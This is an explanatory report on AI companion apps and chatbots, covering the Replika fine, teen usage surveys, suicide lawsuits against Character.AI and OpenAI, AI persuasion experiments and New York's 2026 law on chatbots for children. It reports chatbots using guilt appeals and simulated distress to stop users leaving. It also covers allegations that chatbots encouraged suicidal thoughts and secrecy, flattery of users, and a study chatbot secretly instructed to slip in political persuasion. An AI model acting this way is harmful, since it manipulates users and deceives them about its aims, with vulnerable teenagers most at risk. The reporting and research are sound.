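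The Italian case concerned data protection and children's access, not farewells. The Garante blocked Replika in February 2023 and fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. According to Garante's *AI* (2025), the press release announcing the fine, when the block began Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it did not check users' ages, although it said it excluded minors. The Garante found that the age checks Luka later introduced were still deficient. It also opened a second investigation, into the data used to train the model. The press release notes a pending appeal against the fine.

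Luka disputed part of this. It told the Garante that the mobile app had asked for users' ages even before the block, that adult content was behind a paywall, and that its contract with users gave it a legal basis for running their conversations. After the block, it added age checks to every registration page and a 24-hour wait to stop rejected children from trying again with a new date of birth. It also proposed offering Italians a free version and a paid "romantic" one, using the payment card as a further age check. That might keep some children out, but it would also mean charging adults specifically for romance.

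### Missing a companion

People miss good teachers, so a companion app isn't doing something wrong just because its users would miss it. In research that De Freitas reviews, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology they were asked about, but less than losing a pet. Participants in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues were sad to lose a chatbot after only a month.

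De Freitas distinguishes between seeking comfort and giving care. He would keep the availability and empathetic responses that can comfort people, but remove simulated distress, guilt appeals and pretended restraint, which make leaving harder because people come to feel responsible for a machine. He would also keep validation, though the experiments on sycophancy give reason to doubt that choice, at least where validation means taking the user's side in a quarrel. New York has legislated on chatbots for children, but protection for adults mostly depends on what companies choose to do.

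A mother may tell her son that she will miss him when he leaves for university, and still help him pack. If she invents an illness to keep him at home, she is using his love for her against his interests. A companion app that says "I need you" to someone logging off is closer to the invented illness, because the app isn't harmed when the user leaves, and the company may profit if the user stays. A company could check its own app by giving a random half of its users a plain goodbye for a month, and asking the other half the next morning whether they were glad they had stayed.

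## Teenagers, Character.AI and the lawsuits over suicide

The experiments on farewells enrolled paid adults, but many people who talk to chatbots are still at school. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. Of these teenagers, 64% used chatbots, including about three in ten who used them daily. More than half had used one to look something up (57%) or do schoolwork (54%), while 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The researchers also asked whether AI would do various jobs better or worse than people who do them for a living. Teaching a skill was the only job for which more teenagers chose "better" (34%) than "worse" (26%).

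### What counts as a companion

Two other surveys give very different figures for the use of AI companions. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report for Common Sense Media, found that 72% of American teenagers had used one. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, put the figure at 8% for children aged 10 to 17.

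Robb and Mann told teenagers that companions were "digital friends or characters" and that ChatGPT or Claude could count if used that way. Herbert and colleagues asked children which apps they had used, and counted only those marketed mainly for friendship, emotional support or romance.

| Survey | Who answered | What they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Used any chatbot | 64% |
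| Robb and Mann | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Used any chatbot as a companion | 72% |
| Herbert and colleagues | Australians aged 10 to 17 | Used an app marketed as a companion | 8% |
| McClain and colleagues | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Robb and Mann | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Used a companion for emotional or mental health support | 12% |

The 72% figure is probably too high, because it exceeds the share that Pew found using any chatbot. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with models such as ChatGPT. The two American surveys produced the same result on emotional support.

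Counting only companion app users misses most of the children who confide in a chatbot. Half of the Australian children who had used an ordinary assistant had used it for something personal, such as getting health advice or talking about their feelings. Among parents whose child had used an assistant, 85% knew about it, compared with 43% of parents whose child had used a companion app. Herbert and colleagues recruited families from online volunteer panels, so their figures may be less representative than Pew's.

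### Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta

Character.AI lets people create characters and talk with them, and until late 2025 it accepted users as young as 13. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking with a character inspired by *Game of Thrones*. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had invested heavily in it. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence, product liability and unfair business practices, according to Courthouse News.

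According to Futurism's summary of the complaint, Garcia alleged that the app's chatbots sexually and emotionally abused her son, leading to obsessive use, mental suffering and finally his death. She also alleged that characters posed as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) criticised design features including "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

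Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. Her parents sued in September 2025. They alleged that she had told a character called Hero about her suicidal feelings, and that it had kept the conversation going without directing her to help or alerting anyone. They also accused the company of designing characters that drew her away from her family and friends.

Both families blamed the app's design as well as particular messages. The company decides whether to admit 13-year-olds, whether a character may claim to be human, and what happens when a child mentions suicide.

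### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred it. The company compared the case to earlier lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons and Dragons. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected the argument "at least for now", the Associated Press reported (Payne, 2025, *In lawsuit over teen’s death, judge rejects arguments*). She was "not prepared" to treat the chatbots' output as speech "at this stage", according to the agency's story on Cheddar. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output and allowed claims against Google to continue.

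A judge deciding such a request assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore made no finding about what caused Sewell's death.

Free-speech advocates criticised the ruling. The campaign group FIRE called Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argued that it was wrong. They worry that if a company must pay whenever its words contribute to a tragedy, it may suppress much that people are entitled to read. However, nobody at Character.AI wrote the messages Sewell received, and failing to check users' ages does not express an opinion.

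Conway allowed the product liability claims so far as they concerned defects in the app and not ideas it expressed. The two are hard to separate in a chatbot. A rule that a character must stop role-playing when a child mentions suicide is a safety feature, but it also controls what the character may say.

No higher court resolved the question in this case. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia, Juliana's parents and several other families on confidential terms. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it. The settlements are also poor evidence of whether the chatbots caused harm, because a company may settle a weak claim to avoid years of publicity or a strong one to avoid losing.

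### No more open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI had already changed its product. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use its characters to make videos and stories. The company mentioned questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when its content filters worked perfectly. That went further than promising better filters, but it was not an admission that the app had harmed anyone.

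The limit works only if Character.AI can identify who is under 18, and it covers only that product. In Pew's survey, taken just before the announcement, 9% of American teenagers used Character.AI and 59% used ChatGPT, according to Ben's Bites' *A survey of 1,458 US teens*. A teenager who loses access to a character on Character.AI can ask ChatGPT to play it.

### The Raine family's case against OpenAI

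Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. He died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. According to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

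The family also alleges that OpenAI had technology to cut off certain conversations and used it to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Tech Justice Law Project, one of two firms representing the family, expects to submit evidence that OpenAI's safety team objected to releasing GPT-4o.

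OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it called the death a tragedy but argued that his full chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's consent and barred users from bypassing its safeguards.

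Much of what each side says could be true, because a chatbot could give someone a crisis line's number a hundred times and still write something dangerous another time. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but it has not acknowledged that this caused Adam's death. The totals matter less than what ChatGPT wrote at particular moments, especially when Adam was thinking of telling someone.

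The case is still far from a verdict. In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined it with 11 other suits, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused them all until a trial judge took over. In the petition for that order, lawyers for several other plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT's memory, humanlike manner, flattery and constant availability created psychological dependence. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still deciding which lawyers would lead them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

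Eight state attorneys general filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October, following one by Florida in June, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, including to parents. They also cite the flattery and imitated emotion of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to make them dependent. A finding that OpenAI misled parents would not establish that ChatGPT caused a suicide.

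### What the deaths can and cannot show

Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote and how a teenager replied, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. A teenager who had suicidal thoughts before using a chatbot could still have died partly because of it. A jury may have to decide whether ChatGPT probably contributed to one boy's death, but its verdict would not show how often chatbots contribute to suicide.

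Nobody has measured the suicide rate among teenagers who use Character.AI, and a list of deaths isn't enough to calculate it. In 2025, 9% of American teenagers, nearly two million people, used the app. If about 6 in every 100,000 of them died by suicide each year, roughly the recent American rate for this age group, there would be more than 100 deaths a year even if the app had no effect. If the app instead caused ten deaths and prevented fifteen, the overall rate would fall slightly, even though ten families would have lost a child because of it.

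In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people of all ages, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Here too, the estimate does not measure how many of them ChatGPT helps or harms.

Comparing suicide rates among users and non-users would be misleading, because troubled teenagers are more likely to seek out companions. In Australia, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion app, compared with 7% of children without any disability or diagnosis. Suppose that one child in ten has such a condition, that these children face ten times the suicide risk of other children, and that the two groups use companions at these rates. Users would then die by suicide about 60% more often than non-users, even if the apps were harmless.

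Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, found that 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. The report acknowledges that AI use could cause loneliness or result from it.

Character.AI's age limit could provide better evidence. Researchers could follow teenagers who used the app heavily before November 2025 and similar teenagers who had never used it, and compare changes in their sleep, loneliness and friendships. They could also run a trial like the one in which adults gave up AI for two weeks. Neither study would be large enough to detect an effect on suicide, but either could show whether companions affect problems that often come before it.

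### Teenagers and students who say chatbots helped

Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 adult students who used the chatbot Replika and reported in 2024 that 30 of them said it had stopped them thinking about suicide. Nobody knows what those 30 people would have done without the app, but the lawsuits have the same weakness, so the students' accounts should be taken as seriously as the families'.

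Everyday benefits are more common. Among the American teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey who had used companions, 39% said they had practised social skills with them and then used those skills in real life, most often to start a conversation. Fourteen per cent used companions because they didn't feel judged. In Australia, 27% of teenagers who were gay, bisexual, still working out their sexuality or otherwise sexually diverse had used a companion app, compared with 8% of straight teenagers. Herbert and colleagues suggest that some of these sexually diverse teenagers may be looking for understanding they can't find among people they know. The group included only 96 teenagers, so the 27% is approximate.

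Robb and Mann still recommend that nobody under 18 use AI companions, because testers easily got dangerous replies from them. But a ban would also take companions away from teenagers who have no one else to talk to, and those teenagers may not get a counsellor instead.

A chatbot that clinicians design and supervise might be a better alternative. In 2025 a team at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points among depressed people who used Therabot and 2.6 points among those on a waiting list. Staff watched the conversations and could step in when someone was at risk.

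The trial shows that talking to a chatbot can relieve serious symptoms, at least compared with waiting. It doesn't show that Therabot works as well as a therapist, or that it would suit a 14-year-old. Therabot's success also isn't evidence in favour of Character.AI, which did not design its characters as treatment.

### What teenagers learn from a companion

Teenagers have also described struggling to stop using Character.AI. In a study published in 2026, Drexel University researchers analysed 318 posts on a Reddit forum about Character.AI by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using the chatbot for comfort or creative play and then become strongly attached to it. They described needing more time with it, feeling distressed without it, and going back after deciding to quit. Some had lost sleep, fallen behind at school or grown apart from people they knew.

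These posts cannot show how common over-reliance is, because teenagers who use an app without trouble have little reason to write about quitting it. Posters often stopped when they recognised the harm, became busier offline, or found the app had become more restrictive. The last reason suggests that Character.AI's age limit may help some heavy users, though others may move to another app.

In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 42% of daily AI users said it would be hard to go without AI for a month. This figure includes AI used for homework and search, so it doesn't measure attachment to a companion. A quarter of the children who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI said it sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people did.

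A 2026 commentary in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* discusses what young people learn about relationships from chatbots. What they learn could affect far more teenagers than suicide does. For most, companions have not displaced friends. In Robb and Mann's survey, 80% of those who had used companions spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6% did the reverse. But a third had discussed something important or serious with a companion instead of a person.

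Whether that does harm probably depends on how the chatbot responds. Eleven per cent of the companion users had practised apologising or settling a conflict and then used the skill in real life. A companion can help a shy boy find the words for an apology. But if it always accepts his apology at once, he doesn't practise waiting while a friend is still angry.

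## Eight weeks of hidden persuasion compared with one open conversation

The families suing Character.AI and OpenAI allege that chatbots influenced teenagers over months of private conversation, but most experiments on AI persuasion last about 15 minutes. Researchers pay adults to discuss a political question with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and ask their opinions before and after. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a longer and more realistic test, in which the chatbot hid its aim and people mostly talked about whatever they liked.

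They had in mind xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The insertions were so clumsy that people noticed, but a company could instruct its chatbot to push an opinion more subtly.

### An argument slipped into other conversations

The researchers built a chatbot service much like ChatGPT, and they recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when people had got used to the service, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. They paid each person $4 for every week in which that person had at least ten conversations.

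For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a secret instruction about universal basic income, a policy of paying everyone a regular sum whether or not they work. It argued against the policy with supporters and for it with opponents. It could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation. Someone who asked whether AI would replace accountants might have got an ordinary answer followed by a brief case for a basic income. The other 1,738 people had the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, 632 of them had one open conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view of basic income.

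Velez and colleagues chose a subject that few Americans have firm opinions about and that is relevant to many everyday questions. Both qualities should have made hidden persuasion easier.

| Movement towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Plausible range | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
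| On a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Position on a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation changed opinions about ten times as much. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas the last hidden argument someone read could have been weeks old. The hidden effect was 0.10 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, but that group was not random, so the figure is tentative. Velez and colleagues had planned a survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect would have lasted.

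### Why hidden persuasion did so little

Basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, the secretly instructed chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of its users. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news page and buttons suggesting financial topics to discuss. Even so, 40% of the chatbot's users never encountered the subject. Its users had about 65 conversations on average over the eight weeks, and it argued its assigned side in 1.2 of them.

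Some people also saw basic income mentioned without a clear argument for the chatbot's side, because the chatbot often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubts. Among those who completed the final survey, the secret instruction raised the share who saw at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from these additional people, their opinions moved by an average of 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 SD. That is twice the overall effect but only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation, so the rarity of such arguments explains only part of the difference.

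The hidden arguments were also weak. In a typical conversation that raised basic income, the sentences naming it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Exposure to more of these arguments didn't seem to make people more likely to change their minds. The researchers used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to persuade them. The top third went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

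Although the chatbot was restrained, people given the secretly instructed version were slightly more likely than others to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them (0.12 and 0.13 SD), and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it (0.11 SD for each). But they trusted it about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. Everyone had agreed to join a study that might expose them to persuasion, which may have made them more watchful than ordinary users.

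### When the subject is certain to come up

In an earlier experiment on the same service, Velez and colleagues tested the effect of a hidden instruction when people were discussing the subject it concerned. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to talk with the chatbot about social media. With some participants, chosen at random, the chatbot followed a secret instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. With the rest, it gave both sides.

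Opinions in the first group moved 0.168 SD towards the chatbot's side compared with the second. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, and after nine weeks it was about 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. The clearest changes were in beliefs about whether heavy use harms young people and whether scientists agree that social media is harmful. Support for banning under-16s from social media did not detectably change. A slanted chatbot may therefore change what people believe about the facts without changing the policies they support.

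Velez and colleagues regard this experiment as closer to open persuasion because they told people what to discuss. But the chatbot still concealed its aim, and with a companion the right subject often comes up without any instruction. Elections and voting accounted for only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, but users of a companion talk about their own lives every day. A company that wanted its companion to make users think less of their friends, or more of a paid upgrade, would not have to wait for a conversation about automation. The woman whose companion told her that her parents might not understand how much a concert meant to her had raised the subject herself.

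The small effect in the main experiment therefore doesn't show that companions are safe, nor does the side experiment show that they are harmful. A woman knows far more about her sister than about basic income, and may be harder to persuade about her sister. Multiplying 0.168 SD by the number of days she uses the app would also be wrong, because people who saw more arguments about basic income were no more persuaded than the rest. But a user who notices bias in a general chatbot can switch to another, while one who has grown attached to a companion may put up with it.

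No experiment has yet combined the two conditions. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, people discussed their own lives with a chatbot for a month, but the chatbot was not set up to promote an opinion. Hidden persuasion would also be harder to detect in such personal conversations. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could catch a company by repeatedly sending its chatbot the same questions and checking the answers for a political slant. That would work for questions about basic income, but a companion's reply about someone's sister depends on months of conversation that no outsider has read.

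### Debaters, canvassers and a faster typist

The effect of the open conversation about basic income was not unusual. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with people likely to be persuasive, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten British policy questions, spent about eight hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Members of the public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a debater, another human persuader or an AI, typically for 14 minutes.

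| Who did the persuading | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

All the shifts are relative to people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at each point in their own conversations. They then used more facts, but the improvement in their results could be due to chance.

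The AI was more persuasive largely because it wrote more. Its average reply ran to 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones. People were poor at telling which persuaders had made things up.

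This kind of persuasion has little to do with understanding the other person. A parent or friend may have advantages the debaters lacked. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that all their persuaders were strangers to the people they messaged, and that an AI might not beat someone the listener already knows and trusts. A father trying to talk his daughter out of leaving school can mention the teacher she likes and try again at the weekend. The experiment also took place entirely in writing, with copying and pasting disabled.

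### How quickly the effect fades

Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again 5 to 10 months later (about 10 months for most). Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's remaining effect is probably above zero (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3), but the human persuaders' could easily be zero.

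Effects on behaviour faded as well. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

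Other experiments suggest that much of the loss comes early. About 60% of the effect of the social media conversations remained after three weeks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking politics with GPT-4o remained after a month. These figures come from different topics and groups of people, so together they do not show how one effect fades over time.

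A single conversation with a campaign's chatbot is less worrying because its effect fades, and the campaign would have to reach the same voter again before polling day to renew it. A companion talks to its user again the next evening, before much of the effect has faded. Repetition might maintain or strengthen an opinion, or people might stop listening. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repetition among the questions for future research.

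### What personal information adds

Personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive in the largest test, although many people fear that a companion's knowledge of its user will make it far more so. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues enrolled 76,977 British adults and tried several ways of tailoring arguments to them. In one, they gave the model the person's opinion and reasons for holding it. In others, they trained models on such answers together with details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added about 2.3 points.

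A smaller experiment seems to contradict this. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a question, such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms, with either another participant or GPT-4. Some of the human opponents and some of the GPT-4 opponents received six facts about the person they were debating, including age, education and political affiliation. In the paper's best-known result, GPT-4 with these facts raised by 81.2% the odds of people agreeing more with their opponent.

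That figure compares GPT-4, which had the facts, to human opponents who did not, so it mixes the effect of personalisation with the effect of debating an AI. Plain GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% compared with the same human opponents, but this difference could be due to chance. Dividing the first result by the second isolates the effect of personalisation, which is an increase of about 49% (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49). The plausible range runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The original paper called this effect statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported a calculation error and withdrew the claim. Human opponents who received the same facts did no better than those who did not.

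Google DeepMind's five-day trial is closer to how people use companions, because its 992 participants discussed their relationships. It measured whether people were inclined to take the chatbot's advice, not whether the chatbot could persuade them of a chosen opinion. After the first conversation, people with a personalised chatbot were roughly 0.4 SD less inclined to take its advice than people with a plain one. The gap narrowed over the week, especially for the chatbot that drew on a questionnaire. The researchers suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a chatbot seems to know them before they have got to know it.

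*Tailored to you* also found that people gradually disclosed more to the chatbot that remembered earlier conversations than to the plain one, although they did not report being more open with it. People who used either of these chatbots ended the week less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, while those whose chatbot used the questionnaire did not. The researchers think a chatbot that recalls earlier conversations may feel more like a human adviser, and so replace one more easily. Because everybody in the trial used a chatbot, the trial cannot show how people's comfort would have changed without one.

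In another experiment, the most persuasive AI assistant was the one that had no information about the participants. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people in Britain about an imaginary city that needed flood barriers. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. An AI assistant gave every participant the same arguments for why the experts had exaggerated. For some participants, it explained these arguments with analogies from their jobs or hobbies, and for some, it added praise and emojis.

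Either addition alone reduced the loss of confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100. An assistant that did both was about as persuasive as the plain one. People's decisions depended much less on the assistant's style. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Yazan and colleagues had no group that reconsidered the budget without an assistant, so some of these people might have changed their minds anyway.

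### How these results fit together

The results conflict less than they appear to, partly because the experiments varied so much in size. The results from 77,000 people are consistent with a true benefit from personalisation of under one point, and Salvi and colleagues' experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect or none. Their 81.2% looked like strong evidence for personalisation mainly because many readers mistook it for a comparison between two versions of the AI.

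"Personalisation" can also mean either using what an AI knows about someone to choose an argument, or adding a reference to their hobby to the same argument. Yazan and colleagues tested only the second kind. The references added about 21 words that had nothing to do with flood barriers, and announcing "your background in" something may have made people suspicious. Choosing the right argument could matter more when there is room for only one. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, whereas a model that makes dozens of claims is likely to include a good one without knowing anything about the reader. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

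Age and party are also only rough guides to what will persuade someone. *Tailored to you* reviews research in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones. But when Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had GPT-4 write political texts for individual readers in a study of 835 American adults, the texts changed opinions no more than neutral text did.

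The best estimate is that personalisation adds little to the persuasiveness of a single conversation about politics. That estimate may not hold for a companion that has spent a year learning when its user is lonely and whose approval she wants. An average could also hide a large effect on a few people, as it would have with the model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users.

### What is known about children

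All these chatbot experiments were done on adults. The evidence on children is much thinner and mostly concerns robots. Much of it is also about conformity, which *Sense and Sensibility* (2025), a study of high-school students, distinguishes from persuasion. People conform when they change their answer after hearing what others think, without perceiving any attempt to change their minds.

The best-known experiment dates from 2018, before chatbots based on large language models were widely used. Vollmer and colleagues adapted a classic test by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people judge the lengths of lines after hearing a group give an obviously wrong answer. According to *Asch Meets HRI* (2023), children aged seven to nine did significantly worse when a group of small humanoid robots gave wrong answers. Adults followed a group of people but not a group of robots.

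The experiment doesn't show whether children would follow robots more readily than classmates, because the children did not also take the test with a group of other children. The contrast with adults is also unsettled. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites another experiment in which adults did conform to robots, and suggests that the result depends on the task and on how much people interact with the robots first.

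Teenagers may give in to a robot that argues for a wrong answer. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) had 22 secondary-school students work through a geometry problem with a robot. In the last part, every student produced evidence pointing to the right solution, and the robot then proposed a wrong one and defended it. Three students accepted the wrong solution immediately, 11 more accepted it after a debate, and eight held out. With so few students, the true share who would give in could be from about 40% to 80%. The researchers did not test adults, who might have done no better.

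González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest, from the patterns they saw, that students who think they are good at mathematics may resist more and that frequent chatbot users may resist less. They also suspect that the robot's neutral voice and face made its mistakes seem objective. Larger studies would need to test these ideas. If the ideas are right, a tutor could partly protect its pupils by saying when it is unsure.

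Children's answers about whether a machine influenced them are unreliable. In *Who will you imitate?*, children at a school played a copying game with a robot that sometimes made odd movements. Most said afterwards that they had imitated it, but video showed that they had copied the odd movements less than they claimed. The researchers suspect that the children gave the answer they thought was expected. Interviews could overstate a robot's influence, so researchers need to watch what children do.

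The findings on adults may not apply even roughly to young children. A six-year-old cannot read a 294-word reply or follow 37 factual claims, so an AI would lose much of the advantage it had over the debaters. But she may believe a confident statement about something she has never heard of, such as the Miriat toy's answer about Taiwan, without any argument. None of these experiments measured whether children believe such answers from a toy, or still believe them a month later.

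## New York's 2026 law on chatbots for children

New York legislated without waiting for experiments on children. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that, from 1 January 2027, stops chatbots from presenting themselves as a friend to anyone under 18. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Steyer is not a neutral judge, because his organisation worked on the bill with its sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, and the state's attorney general, Letitia James, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*.

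### What the law bans

New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that people write or speak to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, apps sold as companions, and probably talking toys such as Miko 3. Customer service bots and research or technical tools are exempt only if they cannot discuss anything else. The text does not mention tutoring. A program that answers only algebra questions might be exempt, but ChatGPT's study mode probably would not be.

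The law lists twelve "unsafe" features. Several concern dangerous content, such as promoting suicide, eating disorders or drug abuse, producing sexually explicit material, or encouraging a child to keep secrets or avoid seeking help. Others concern the relationship between the chatbot and the child:

| With a child, a chatbot may not | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions | Miko 3's claim that it "would feel very sad if you went away" |
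| Imply a personal or professional relationship, or act as an authority figure | "I'm your best friend" |
| Offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals | "Please don't leave, I need you!" |
| Flatter the user | Calling a weak essay brilliant |
| Raise the user's emotions unprompted | "Are you still feeling lonely?" |
| Use personal or health information from an earlier session, or from over 12 hours ago | Mentioning last week's quarrel with a friend |

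These bans cover most of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. They may not cover the one that kept adults talking longest, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", because the chatbot doesn't claim a feeling or relationship when it says this. The law restricts replies that maximise engagement only when they override the chatbot's safety guardrails. James can add features to the list by regulation, so she could extend it to cover this farewell.

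The experiments give less support to the ban on using personal information. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, a chatbot's memory affected adults much less than its manner did. Under the ban, a tutor that learned on Monday that a pupil panics in timed tests could not use this on Wednesday. The law makes no exception for safety, so a chatbot apparently could not take account of a remark about suicide that a child had made the night before.

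Some of the wording also covers ordinary teaching. A chatbot that calls itself "your tutor" arguably claims a professional relationship. One that plays Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson suggests that it is a human character. If a pupil asks a chatbot which of two poems it prefers, the law bars it from giving an opinion of its own.

### Age checks and penalties

A company must withhold the banned features from children and from anyone whose age it has not checked. An adult who wants a chatbot that says it loves her will therefore have to pass an age check first. The company may accept a user's word that she is under 18, but not that she is an adult. It must offer more than one way to check, including at least one that either does not rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information used for the check immediately afterwards, unless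 another law requires the company to keep it. James can set more detailed rules.

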